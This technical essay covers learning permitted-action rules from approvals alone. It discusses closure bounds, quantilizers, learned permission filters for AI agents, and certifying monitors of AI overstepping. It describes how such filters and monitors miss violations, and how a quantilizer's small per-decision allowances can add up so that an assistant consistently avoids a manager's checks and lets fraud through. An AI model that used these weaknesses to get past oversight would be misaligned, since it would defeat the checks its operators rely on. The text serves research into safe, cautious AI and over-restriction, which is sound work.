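Lee and colleagues prove that tolerance for mistakes fails in the same way for every class whose intersection class has infinite VC dimension. For any learner and any number of examples, they construct a rule and a distribution for which the learner probably gets a fixed share of acts wrong, even though half of all acts are permitted. The proof draws all the examples from an intersection of k rules, so the same examples fit k different situations. In each situation, a different one of the k rules is true, and half of all acts fall in a region that this rule forbids.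 A learner that does well in every situation has to stay out of all k regions, so it must in effect learn the intersection. As k grows, this takes ever more examples, even for a learner that also sees forbidden acts.

Attias and colleagues show how half of all requests can come to fall on one forbidden act simply because people respond to the learner's rule. In their model, people who fail a published test can change themselves until they pass, as loan applicants might pay off debts to raise a credit score. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true rule accepts every score from ¼ to ¾ except a single score b. People outside that range can move to any score, while people inside it can't move.

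The learner in this example sees both accepted and rejected people, but almost never anyone at exactly b. If it accepts a quarter of all scores or less, it rejects at least a quarter of the population, all of them qualified and unable to move. If it accepts more, it has at least an even chance of accepting a forbidden score, and the half of the population that can move may then go there, because the model assumes the worst about where people move when they have a choice. Either way, the expected error is at least 25%.

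If the applicants did not move, b would hardly matter, because almost none of them would score exactly b. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring act its rule allows behaves like these applicants. Attias and colleagues prove that, for intersection-closed classes with finite VC dimension, the closure works however people move, because it accepts nothing forbidden.

Rules of the form "allow everything except a few bad things" are therefore hard to learn from approvals, even if there is only one bad thing. Valiant's method can still learn exceptions that cover broad categories. For example, "no urgent payments to new suppliers" can be written as the short clause "not urgent, or not new". But an exception that singles out one combination of 20 facts needs a clause with 20 conditions. Nearly 3.5 billion clauses are then possible, and the method would have to delete almost all of them.

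### When the answer must be a rule from the class

The closure may match none of the candidate rules, which is a problem if payment software accepts only policies written in a fixed form or an auditor insists on that form. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always answers with a rule from H. When the examples include forbidden acts, requiring the learner to be proper doesn't change which classes are learnable. Ben-David and colleagues show that it does when all the examples are positive, and they identify exactly which classes a proper learner can still learn.

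In the smallest example, the software accepts only two policies. Both permit paying the rent, but one also permits paying supplier A and the other supplier B. The record contains only rent payments. An unrestricted assistant pays the rent and refuses both suppliers. A proper assistant has to choose one of the two policies, so it may permit the supplier that the firm forbids, and half of all requests may come from that supplier. More rent payments don't help it choose, because both policies permit them.

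The problem becomes easier if there are infinitely many suppliers and each policy permits paying the rent and one supplier. The assistant can then pick the supplier at random from a long list, as with the extra number in the previous section.

Ben-David and colleagues turn this into a general condition, uniform exterior separability. For any small share η, there must be a number M(η), independent of the examples, such that one can always list M(η) rules from the version space with no act outside the closure appearing in more than a share η of them. The list itself may vary with the examples. A class is learnable by a proper learner from positive examples exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension. The learner picks a rule from the list at random.

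The randomness is essential for the rent policies. Without it, the assistant always learns the same policy from a record of 100 rent payments, perhaps "rent and supplier 7". If supplier 7 sends half of all requests and the firm's actual rule is "rent and supplier 8", the assistant is wrong half the time, and more rent payments wouldn't reliably prevent this. In their construction, 17 coin flips are enough to keep the share of wrong decisions below 1% with 99% probability, given enough examples.

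Some classes can be learned without coin flips, but a proper learner then has to sometimes forbid an act it has seen approved. In the previous section's example, the rules are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i}. When the record contains a fair number of both 1s and 2s, a learner without coin flips can use the number of 1s as i, because that count varies by chance from one record to another, much as a random number would. A record with a single 1 and otherwise only 2s doesn't provide enough variation for this, so the learner answers {2}, which forbids 1 even though 1 is in the record.

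Ben-David and colleagues show that such a learner would be open to attack if it always picked a rule that fits the examples. If the 1s are rare, a record with exactly one 1 turns up with probability at least a quarter, and the learner would always give the same answer to it. An opponent could make the extra act in that answer forbidden and very common. To avoid this, an assistant would sometimes have to refuse a payment that the firm had accepted the week before, which the firm would probably see as a fault.

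This class also refutes a conjecture of Natarajan's. Natarajan had proved that a proper learner can learn a class without false permissions only if the class has finite VC dimension and the closure is always one of its rules, and conjectured that the same conditions are necessary even if the learner may make a few. But the closure of 1 and 2 is {1, 2}, which isn't in this class, and a proper learner can still learn the class with a few false permissions. Tolerating rare mistakes therefore extends what is learnable, but only for learners that must output a rule from the class.

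A firm might also want its policy to stay the same when a new approval already fits it, to avoid reviewing a new policy after every routine payment. Ben-David and colleagues show that a proper learner can guarantee this only if the closure is always in the class, which is Natarajan's condition again. Rectangles meet this condition, but the rent policies don't, so for those the firm has to give up either the fixed form or the guarantee that the policy stays the same.

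A weaker goal is to be right eventually. Suppose every policy permits two standard fees, of $1 and $2, and all whole-dollar amounts from some unknown threshold upwards. If the record contains only the two fees, any threshold that a proper learner picks permits every larger amount, and some of those may be forbidden. Choosing the threshold at random doesn't help, because a large enough amount is above nearly any threshold the learner might draw. The learner can instead set the threshold equal to the number of examples so far. Its false permissions then stop once the record is longer than the true threshold, which is close to the eventual success that E. Mark Gold studied for languages in 1967. The firm can't tell when they have stopped without knowing the true threshold, and an unrestricted assistant that paid only the two fees would have been safe from the start.

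## How many examples are needed?

When a class of rules can be learned from approvals, the number of approvals needed depends on how rich the class is and how strict the firm's requirements are. Those requirements are the ε and δ of Valiant's guarantee. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest share of permitted payments that the assistant may refuse, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable chance that an unlucky record makes it refuse more. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the assistant must reach at least 95% coverage with at least 99% probability.

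### Thin strips along the sides of a box

Suppose the firm's rule sets a lower and an upper limit on each of k features, such as the amount and the age. The rule is then a box with 2k sides. The assistant allows only the cases inside the smallest box that contains every example in the record, so it fails to allow cases that are inside the firm's box but outside its own.

Start at one side of the firm's box, say the $500 limit, and move inwards until the strip behind you contains a share ε/2k of permitted payments. With two features and ε = 0.05, that is 1.25%. Do the same from every other side. If the record has at least one payment in each strip, the assistant's box reaches into all of them, so every payment it misses lies in some strip. The 2k strips together contain at most a share ε of payments, so the assistant has met its target. (A small adjustment covers the case where many payments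 have exactly the same amount.)

The record might leave a strip empty. One payment avoids a given strip with probability 1 − ε/2k, so m independent payments all avoid it with probability (1 − ε/2k)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm/2k). With 2k strips, the chance that at least one stays empty is at most 2k · exp(−εm/2k). This is no more than δ when

m ≥ (2k/ε) ln(2k/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 480 approvals for two features and about 6,640 for 20. Reducing the chance of failure, δ, takes far fewer extra approvals than reducing the share of refusals, ε, by the same factor. With two features, cutting δ from 1% to one in a million raises the number from 480 to about 1,220. Halving ε to 2.5% instead doubles the 480 to about 960, and each further halving doubles it again.

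### What the assistant may still refuse

After 480 approvals, the assistant may still refuse one permitted payment in 20. Each refused payment is larger, smaller, older or newer than every approved one. With 20 features, a payment can fall outside the approved range in 40 ways rather than these four, so the assistant needs many more examples.

The target weights all payments equally, regardless of their importance. Suppose one permitted payment in 1,000 is for more than $200. There is a 62% chance that a record of 480 approvals contains none of these, in which case the assistant refuses everything between $200 and $500. It can still meet its target easily because such payments are rare, but they may be the ones the firm cares about most.

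On average, the assistant does much better than 95%. If we pick one of m + 1 permitted payments at random as the new payment and use the others as the record, the box around the record excludes the new payment only if it lies further in some direction than all the others. With k features, at most 2k payments can do that, so the chance that the assistant refuses the next permitted payment is at most 2k/(m + 1). Hanneke uses the same argument for learners given both positive and negative examples. With two features, the chance is below 1% after 480 approvals and at most 5% after 79. Protecting the firm against an unlucky record takes more approvals, but a sharper calculation shows that about 200 are enough for 99% confidence. The strip argument's figure of 480 is therefore more than twice as many as necessary.

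### Every class closed under intersection

The same reasoning works for any class closed under intersection. If its VC dimension is d, then at most d of the examples determine the closure. For boxes with two features, these are the payments with the lowest and highest amounts and ages. The firm could delete all the other payments from the record without changing the assistant's box.

This gives a general bound through a counting argument that goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth (1986). Suppose the closure misses more than a share ε of permitted acts. Then some d of the m examples have a closure that misses more than ε and still contains the other m − d examples. For any given choice of d examples, this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Multiplying that by the number of ways to choose d examples from m bounds the chance of failure. With the same targets as before, 520 approvals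 are enough for two features and about 4,540 for 20, so this argument gives a smaller number than the strip argument when there are many features.

For small ε, the number of examples in this bound grows like (d/ε) log(1/ε). Auer and Ortner showed in the 2000s that the closure needs only about (d log d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. They removed the log d for some intersection-closed classes and asked whether it could go for all of them. Darnstädt proved in 2015 that it could. Hanneke soon gave another proof, with constants about 15 times smaller for large d. In Hanneke's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the closure misses at most a share

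(21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m

of permitted acts. The number of examples needed is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

Hanneke's proof uses the fact that the closure never shrinks as examples are added. It splits the record of m examples into two halves. If the closure of the first half misses a share p of permitted acts, then about N = pm/2 examples from the second half fall in the missed region, where they serve as a fresh sample. By the cruder bound, the final closure misses only about (d/N) log(N/d) of that region, which is about (2d/m) log(pm/2d) of all permitted acts. Applying the same argument to the first half shows that p is itself of order d/m, so pm/2d is of constant order and the logarithm no longer grows with d or m.

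For practical sizes, the large constants in Hanneke's formula outweigh the savings from removing the logarithm. The formula requires about 3,500 approvals with two features and 18,600 with 20, far more than the elementary arguments do. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) later reduced the constant 21 to about 2.8, using the fact that the closure stays the same when examples that don't determine it are deleted. With 20 features, this reduces the part of the bound that depends on d from 16,800 approvals to about 2,200.

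### The one-centred star number

If a class of rules is not closed under intersection, the VC dimension of its intersection class, rather than its own VC dimension, gives the right count of examples. Hanneke (2024) proved in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that the intersection class's VC dimension equals the one-centred star number, which is easier to work out because it depends only on the original rules.

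The star number s is the length of the longest list of acts in which any single act might be the only forbidden one. One rule in the class, called the centre of the star, labels every act on the list 1, for "permitted". For each act on the list, the class also contains a rule that forbids only that act and permits the rest of the list.

Suppose a firm will pay either all of its 50 suppliers or all but one. The rule "pay everyone" is the centre, and for each supplier there is a rule that excludes only that one, so the star number is 50. The VC dimension is only 1. For rules of the form "amount between a and b", both numbers are 2.

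How large a star can be depends on its centre. Given any list of amounts that the firm forbids, for each amount on the list there is a narrow range that permits it and none of the others, so there is no limit to how large a star centred on "forbidden" can be. An assistant can therefore learn a range from approvals alone, but not from refusals alone.

By Hanneke's theorem, a class requires (s + log(1/δ))/ε positive examples, up to a constant factor, whether or not it is closed under intersection. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this count is tight even for learners that may make a few false permissions, as long as they can answer with any set of acts.

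Some learners must answer with a rule from the class and may not use randomness. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) shows that it may be impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) that such a learner can succeed.

### Why fewer examples are not enough

Suppose all 50 suppliers are legitimate. One sends most of the invoices, and each of the other 49 sends 0.25%. In a record of 200 approved payments, about 24 go to the small suppliers on average, and some suppliers will appear more than once. So at least half the time, the record includes no more than 24 of the 49. The 25 or more missing suppliers together send at least 6.25% of the invoices. Any one of them might be the exception, so an assistant that must be safe has to refuse them all. It therefore misses its 95% target at least half the time, which means 200 approved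 payments are too few.

Hanneke gives the general version, in which the firm permits all s acts that form a star. Of these acts, s − 1 have probability 1/(2m) each, and the last has the remaining probability. A record of m examples then contains about (s − 1)/2 draws of the rare acts, so at least half the time, at least half of the rare acts are unseen. The closure excludes the unseen acts, which then make up a share of at least (s − 1)/(4m). Keeping this share to at most ε takes at least (s − 1)/(4ε) examples, which is 245 for the 50 suppliers.

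The required confidence level sets a separate minimum on the number of examples. If one permitted act makes up slightly more than 5% of payments, a record of 89 approved payments has just over a 1% chance of not including it. To keep that chance below 1%, the assistant needs at least 90 approvals, even when the star number is 2.

For boxes, the two minimums leave a gap below the numbers that are known to be enough.

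| Bound, for 95% coverage with 99% confidence | 2 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| No safe learner can manage with fewer | 90 | 195 |
| Enough, by the strip argument | 480 | About 6,640 |
| Enough, by counting the examples that determine the box | 520 | About 4,540 |
| Enough, by Hanneke's 2016 formula | About 3,500 | About 18,600 |

The minimums are for the least favourable distribution of payments, so a firm with a more favourable one may need fewer examples. The numbers in the other rows are enough for any distribution, provided the recorded payments are independent draws from it. If the firm pays the same invoice every month, 480 entries may contain far less information than 480 independent draws.

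### What the missing refusals cost

A learner that sees both permitted and forbidden acts needs about (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples if it uses the best method, where d is the VC dimension of the original class. If it sees only permitted acts, the star number s replaces d, so the number of extra examples it needs depends on how much larger s is than d.

If the class is closed under intersection, s equals d, and the closure needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best method that also uses refusals. Bousquet and colleagues note that picking an arbitrary rule that fits both the positive examples and the refusals can require more examples than the closure does, by a factor of log(1/ε).

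Learning from approvals alone also takes few extra examples for any class that a proper learner (one that must answer with a rule from the class) can learn this way. Ben-David and colleagues show that such a learner needs only (d + log(1/δ))/ε positive examples, up to logarithmic factors, because their condition for proper learning keeps s close to d. For any s acts that form a star, and any nonempty group of them, the condition guarantees a rule that permits that group and forbids the rest. The class can therefore split s − 1 of the acts in every possible way, so d is at least s − 1.

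For the supplier rules, an assistant needs far fewer examples if they include refusals as well as approvals. An assistant that pays every supplier until it sees a refusal makes too many mistakes only if the bad supplier sends more than 5% of requests and none of them is in the record. With a record of 90 requests, the chance of this is below 1%, however many suppliers there are. With approvals alone, the assistant needs at least 245 examples for 50 suppliers and about 25,000 for 5,000 suppliers.

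Fewer examples are needed partly because the guarantee is weaker. After 90 requests without a refusal, the assistant pays everyone, including a fraudster who has yet to send an invoice. A record without refusals doesn't help a firm that can't accept even one fraudulent payment, so its assistant still has to refuse every supplier it hasn't seen. Refusals help this firm only if one of them happens to identify the fraudster.

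If a rule allows everything on one side of a straight line, no finite number of approvals can guarantee 95% coverage, because the star number is infinite even with two features. When the examples also include refusals, engineers often learn such rules with a support vector machine, which picks the line that leaves the widest gap between permitted and forbidden examples. With n features, it needs about (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Bousquet and colleagues proved that this is as few as possible, up to a constant factor, answering a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1974. The method doesn't work on approvals alone, because there is no gap to measure.

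## How much capability does caution cost?

An assistant that learns only from approvals will refuse some payments that the firm would have accepted. Coverage measures how common those payments are, but not what they are worth. Let v(x) be the value of act x to the firm. The cost of caution is

max v(x) over x in P − max v(x) over x in A.

The first term is the value of the best permitted act, and the second is the value of the best act the learner allows. Doing nothing is always an option and has a value of zero, so an assistant that refuses everything loses the whole value of the best permitted act.

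### High coverage can hide a large loss

Suppose again that the firm's record of 480 approvals includes no payment above $200, so the assistant refuses all larger ones but can still meet its 95% target. Then a supplier that usually sends a $60 invoice every month offers a year's supply for $450. The firm's rule permits this payment, but the assistant refuses it because it has never seen one that large, and goes on paying $60 a month. Its coverage of bulk offers is zero, and its caution costs the firm $270 over the year.

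This is likely to happen often, because a firm that gives an assistant more freedom hopes it will find savings the staff missed, and the payments that produce those savings will tend to look different from past ones.

Low coverage, on the other hand, can cost almost nothing. The box around the five small payments, which ends at $80 and day 21, covers only about 8% of the permitted combinations. Suppose the assistant has a $70 invoice to pay and the firm earns 5% interest on its cash, so the best permitted choice is to pay on day 30. Because the box ends at day 21, the assistant pays then, and the firm loses nine days of interest, about 9 cents.

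A restriction may hardly affect most tasks but stop a few completely. *Permission Denied* (2026) measured how often restrictions set by hand blocked AI coding agents. The strictest policy blocked agents at least once in a third of trials (675 of 2,051). Of the 88 tasks with complete records, five accounted for half of all blocked actions, and 14 had none. Retries explain part of this concentration, since an agent blocked from network access tried about ten times on average.

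### Missed acts in two dimensions and in ten

How much the closure misses depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose the only assumption about the permitted set is that it is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The closure is then the convex hull of the examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. No number of examples guarantees a useful closure for every distribution, but if the examples are spread evenly over the permitted set, the hull eventually fills it.

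How fast the hull fills the permitted set depends on the pieces that a straight cut can slice off. If a piece contains less than 1/n of the set, n examples will often leave it empty. Imre Bárány and David Larman proved that, for large n, the share of the set that the hull misses behaves like the volume that all such pieces together cover, as *A universal deviation inequality for random polytopes* (2013) recounts.

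If the boundary curves smoothly, a slice of depth h is about √h wide in each of the other d − 1 directions, so its volume is about h · h^((d−1)/2), or h^((d+1)/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives a depth of n^(−2/(d+1)). Together the slices form a shell of about that depth, so the missed share shrinks at the same rate.

| | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| The missed share shrinks like | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/11) |
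| To halve it, multiply the examples by | 2.8 | 45 |
| To cut it to a tenth, multiply them by | 32 | About 316,000 |
| Share of a ball missed after 1,000 examples | About 3% | More than 85% |
| Share of a ball missed after 1,000,000 examples | About 0.03% | More than 40% |

The last two rows are for a disc and a ten-dimensional ball. A new act must lie outside the hull if no example lies further out in its direction. This is likely for acts near the surface, and in ten dimensions 65% of the ball's volume lies within the outermost tenth of its radius.

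A new act falls outside the hull exactly when adding it would create a new corner, so the missed share is about the same as the share of examples that are corners. Besau, Gusakova and Thäle (2024) trace this identity to Bradley Efron in *Random polytopes in convex bodies*. Of 1,000 random examples, about 34 are corners in a disc, but most are corners in a ten-dimensional ball.

According to *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (2015), no method can shrink the worst-case error at a faster rate than the hull does when the examples are spread evenly. For regions with flat sides the hull does better, with a missed share of order (ln n)^(d−1)/n. But with ten features, this expression stays above 1 until n reaches about 25 trillion, so it gives no useful bound for a record of realistic size.

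Knowing the form of the rule helps far more. If the assistant knows that the rule sets separate limits on ten features, its closure is a box. After 1,000 approvals, it refuses the next permitted payment at most 2% of the time, by the 2k/(m + 1) bound. Both assistants use ten features, so nearly all of the difference comes from the extra shapes the first one had to consider.

Even boxes miss many new examples when there are thousands of features. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) fitted a box around the internal representations of 9,900 toxic texts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The box contained only 23% of new toxic texts, compared with 83% when they used representations from GPT-2, an older and smaller model. These examples were harmful texts, but the geometry is the same for permitted acts.

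Kezins and colleagues explain the low figure by saying that the larger model spreads its representations of harm widely. The number of dimensions may account for much of it. The model describes a text with 4,096 numbers, so the box has 8,192 sides and the bound allows it to miss up to 83% of new texts. It missed 77%. For the smallest GPT-2, which uses 768 numbers, the bound is about 16%, and the box missed 17%. (The bound is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that the directions of the sides are fixed in advance, and these were fitted to the examples.)

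The loss of value can be much smaller than the loss of volume. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction, from 0 at the centre of the ball to 100 at the best permitted act. After 1,000 examples, the best act in the hull scores about 99 in two dimensions and about 79 in ten, although the ten-dimensional hull misses more than 85% of the ball. With a million examples, the best score in ten dimensions rises to about 94.

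With a score of this kind, the best act in the hull is always at a corner, and every corner is a recorded example. An assistant limited to the hull therefore can't score higher than the best recorded example. A box can allow higher-scoring acts, because it can include one that combines the largest amount from one payment with the latest date from another.

### Safe regions that a robot can't cross

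A robot also needs its permitted acts to connect, so that it can get from one to another. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, studied robots that infer where obstacles are from successful demonstrations. An earlier method kept the robot inside the guaranteed-safe region, which contains the positions that are free of obstacles in every layout consistent with the demonstrations. This region is the closure again, and they point out that it "can be tiny or disconnected".

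The closure for rules made of two rectangles was disconnected too, because it consisted of twelve separate payments, but the assistant could still make any of the twelve. A robot arm, however, has to pass through every position between its start and its goal. If the start and goal lie in different pieces of the safe region, the arm has no guaranteed-safe route, however large the pieces are. In a cluttered home, the demonstrations would have to reveal every relevant obstacle before such a route existed.

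Chou and colleagues therefore stopped requiring plans to be safe under every layout. Their robot starts with a probability for each layout, discards the layouts that the demonstrations contradict and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then looks for the most efficient route that is safe with at least a chosen probability. If 1,000 equally likely layouts remain and the required probability is 99%, the route may be unsafe in at most 10 of them. In another version, the robot minimizes the expected number of violations. In both versions, it updates the probabilities with what it senses along the route and plans again.

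In tests on a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor drone, the method was safer and more efficient than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee now depends on the starting probabilities. If these assign a very low probability to a real obstacle, the robot may plan a route straight through it and count the plan as 99% safe.

A system can sometimes enlarge its safe region without taking any such risk. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) consider a machine whose laws of motion are partly unknown. They start it only from states that are safe under every model that still fits the data. Each run rules out some models, which can make new starting states safe.

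For linear systems with n state variables, when the algorithm looks one step ahead, it either learns the exact laws in at most n safe runs or proves that no sequence of safe runs can reveal them. In the second case, the machine can't get the missing information safely, so somebody has to supply it.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor proposed a different relaxation in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, which limits expected harm instead of the probability of breaking a rule. In Taylor's example, an AI studies burritos that people have made and then has to make one in a nanofactory, a machine that places individual atoms. Let b(x) be the probability that the ordinary process produces burrito x, and f(x) the probability that the AI does. The AI's bits of unnaturalness are

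u = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x).

With u = 0, the AI copies the ordinary process exactly. With u = 3, it is at most eight times as likely as people are to make any particular burrito.

Now let c(x) be the harm that burrito x does, which is zero or more. Since f(x) is at most 2ᵘ · b(x) for every burrito, multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up gives

expected harm under f ≤ 2ᵘ · expected harm under b.

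If ordinary payments lose the firm an average of 1 cent each through fraud and error, an assistant with 3 bits loses at most 8 cents per payment on average, whatever it is trying to achieve. Nobody has to list the candidate rules or say which acts are harmful, but the firm needs to know b accurately, and its ordinary payments must do little harm on average. Unlike the closure, this method permits some forbidden acts. If one ordinary payment in a million is fraudulent, an assistant with 10 bits could make about one in a thousand of its payments fraudulent.

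The bound applies to Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks ordinary acts by score and picks one at random from the top share q. Each of those acts becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so u = log₂(1/q). MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 paper on the idea, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. If it picks at random from the top 1% of ordinary trading strategies, the expected harm from crashes is at most 100 times that of ordinary trading.

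When ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a few bits are enough to get most of the benefit.

| Share of ordinary acts it picks from | Average score | Bits | Expected harm multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Top one in a million | Almost 100 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

An assistant needs more bits when most of the value lies in rare acts. If staff accept an offer like the $450 offer once in every 1,000 payments, an assistant that always accepts needs about 10 bits. If they never do, b(x) is zero and no finite number of bits is enough.

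Taylor pointed out that any new way of making burritos uses many bits under this measure, even if it is harmless, because it produces burritos that the old ways almost never produced. The AI could therefore be limited to making close copies of existing burritos. Taylor saw no clear solution to this problem, because the AI would need some way to tell safe departures from dangerous ones, and positive examples don't provide that knowledge.

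The bound also ignores lost benefits. Suppose that, through long chains of accidents, half of all ordinary burritos do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. Expected harm is 500, and the net effect is zero. The AI can use a single bit to select only the harmful half. Expected harm then doubles to 1,000, as the bound allows, but the net effect falls to −1,000. A commenter on the post made the related point that a quantilizer's utility can fall below a random actor's by any amount.

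### A hundred decisions at 0.1 bit each

Small allowances can add up over a series of decisions. A quantilizer allowed 0.1 bit discards the worst 6.7% of ordinary acts and picks at random from the rest. Suppose it makes 100 such decisions. If the harm from each decision depends on that decision alone, the total expected harm rises by at most 7.2%, because 2^0.1 is about 1.072. If the harm depends on how the decisions combine, the bits add up to 10, and the bound allows 2^10, or 1,024, times the ordinary harm.

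The larger figure can occur. Suppose a manager takes a second look at 6.7% of ordinary payments. The checked payments take longer, so the assistant gives them the lowest scores and discards them. In ordinary work, about one in 1,024 runs of 100 payments includes no second look, but the assistant's runs never include one. A fraud that any second look would expose now always succeeds, even though each decision was at most slightly unusual.

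To keep the whole run within 1 bit, the firm could limit each decision to 0.01 bit. The assistant could then discard only the worst 0.7% of acts each time, which leaves it little room to do better than the staff.

Taylor worried about a similar effect with burritos. Many burritos from the same distribution f would together reveal most of f, and f might itself carry a dangerous message. One possible remedy was to limit how unusual the process that produces f may be, but Taylor hadn't worked this out in detail.

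### A filter trained only on safe text

Engineers have also built cautious filters without such bounds. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, trained one on about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections and no harmful ones. Three language models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The filter measures where a new prompt lies relative to the safe ones and flags it if the measurements are unusual.

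They built two versions. One models the measurements with a mixture of bell curves. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group and so doesn't need a gap between two groups.

The table gives the rate of false prohibitions, which is the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

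| Test | Bell-curve version | Boundary version |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench (includes safe requests that sound risky) | 22.2% | 25.2% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| XSTest (safe and unsafe requests that look alike) | 81.4% | 87.6% |

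On OffensEval, this is a large improvement over PolyGuard, a filter built to recognize harmful content, which flags 53.2% of the safe prompts. But Llama Guard 3, another filter of that kind, flags only 14.8% on OR-Bench. A variant of it that gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer flags 36% on HarmBench.

The filter appears to detect unfamiliar text more than harmful text. Offensive social media posts look very different from the instructions in the training data. The safe prompts in these comparisons also came from the same collections as the training data, so the filter could score well partly by recognizing the source. A harmful request phrased as an ordinary instruction resembles the safe examples, so the filter has to flag many of them to catch it. More training data may not help much, since the filter nearly reaches its final accuracy with about 1,000 safe prompts.

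Ganguly and colleagues derive the expected values of their measurements when new prompts come from the same distribution as the safe ones, and prove that some kinds of difference from that distribution will shift those values. These theorems don't put an upper limit on how many harmful prompts get through.

The 95% figure isn't a guarantee either, because finding that threshold requires harmful examples. An operator with only safe examples can choose how many safe prompts to refuse, but can't tell how many harmful ones the filter will miss.

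### Permissions learned from agents' activity

Software permissions look like a good place for caution, because many accounts have far more than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Removing the other 99% would not have prevented any of the work already done. Restricting AI agents this way is harder, because the permissions they need depend on the task and can change halfway through.

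Security engineers have long derived access rules from activity logs. According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), earlier researchers concluded that no such method produces a completely accurate policy and that people have to revise the result. Three recent systems apply this approach to AI agents.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's normal runs and learns which tools it uses, in what order and with what inputs. For numerical features, such as the time of day, it groups similar events and learns a range for each group, so its rules are much like boxes. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from normal runs. It breaks each run into short sequences of tool calls and has a language model summarize the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that knee pain leads to an orthopaedics referral.

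*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first is a classifier, trained partly on labelled attacks, that tracks where the inputs to each action came from. The second is a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from normal runs. The third is a language model that judges cases the first two leave undecided.

| System | Learns from | Forbidden behaviour it missed | Normal behaviour it refused |
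|---|---|---|---|
| Abaev and colleagues | 60 normal runs per application | 2 of 20 runs | 8 of 80 runs |
| Liu and colleagues, hospital test with the best model | Normal runs | 11 of 300 runs | About 10 of 300 runs |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Normal runs and labelled attacks | 3.2% of runs | 3.6% of runs |

These tests used different tasks and attacks, so the rows don't show which system is best. None of the three systems has a guarantee against false permissions.

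The first system departs from the closure in ways that matter for safety. Except for times of day, it allows numerical values up to twice the learned limit. This reduces false prohibitions but also permits acts that no example supports. For text inputs, a language model writes general patterns. With 10 examples, the pattern for one tool accepted any text, and with 60 it became much stricter. The closure instead starts narrow and widens as examples are added.

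Patterns that generalize freely can also fail without anyone noticing. Abaev and colleagues print a rule meant to restrict a research agent to text files in two folders. The last of the pattern's three alternatives matches any path without spaces, so the rule permits text files in every folder.

Sequeira and colleagues' list of known values is closer to a closure because it comes only from normal runs. In the best-performing version, the list settles only 0.8% of actions, the classifier settles 96.1%, and the language model settles the remaining 3.1%.

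They use an example to explain why a judge is needed. A user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file gives an account number the agent has never seen. A closure would refuse, and the user would have to pay the bill by hand. The judge can allow the payment because the user asked for it, but it may also allow a payment to a fraudster whose fake invoice looks real.

Operators can usually move a threshold to stop more attacks, but the system then refuses more permitted requests. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy that people had written, not one learned from examples. At the chosen setting, it stopped 74.6% of attacks and refused 4.7% of permitted requests. A setting that stopped 91.7% of attacks refused 37.7% of permitted requests, and one that stopped 99.9% refused 89.9%.

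*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows what it takes to certify such a filter. Suppose the filter gives each proposed action a suspicion score, and the operator blocks every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of n known violations. If the next violation is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. It gets through only if it scores lower than all n known violations, which has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1).

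With the 52 real cases of overstepping that Anthropic collected, an operator could certify a miss rate of about 1.9% at best. Certifying 0.1% would take 999 cases. The certificate doesn't measure how many permitted actions the filter blocks, and it doesn't hold against an attacker who finds a new kind of violation. With no known violations, this method can certify only a filter that blocks everything.

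## Does it help to know how the examples were chosen?

The closure is safe however the firm's record of approvals came about. If the assistant also knows how the record came about, it can learn from the payments that are missing. The rule "pay anything" fits every possible record, but if the firm picked 50 of its past payments at random and none exceeds $100, the firm probably doesn't allow much larger ones.

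### A limit of $100 or a limit of $1,000

Suppose the firm's limit is either $100 or $1,000, and the record holds five approved payments, all under $100. Suppose also that every permitted amount was equally likely to enter the record. If the limit is $100, all five payments will be under $100. If it is $1,000, each payment has a 1 in 10 chance of being under $100, and the chance that all five are that small is 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore 100,000 times more likely if the limit is $100 than if it is $1,000.

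In general, let |h| be the number of acts that rule h permits. If the examples are independent, even draws from the permitted set, then the probability of a particular record of n examples under h is

1/|h|ⁿ if h permits all of them, and 0 otherwise.
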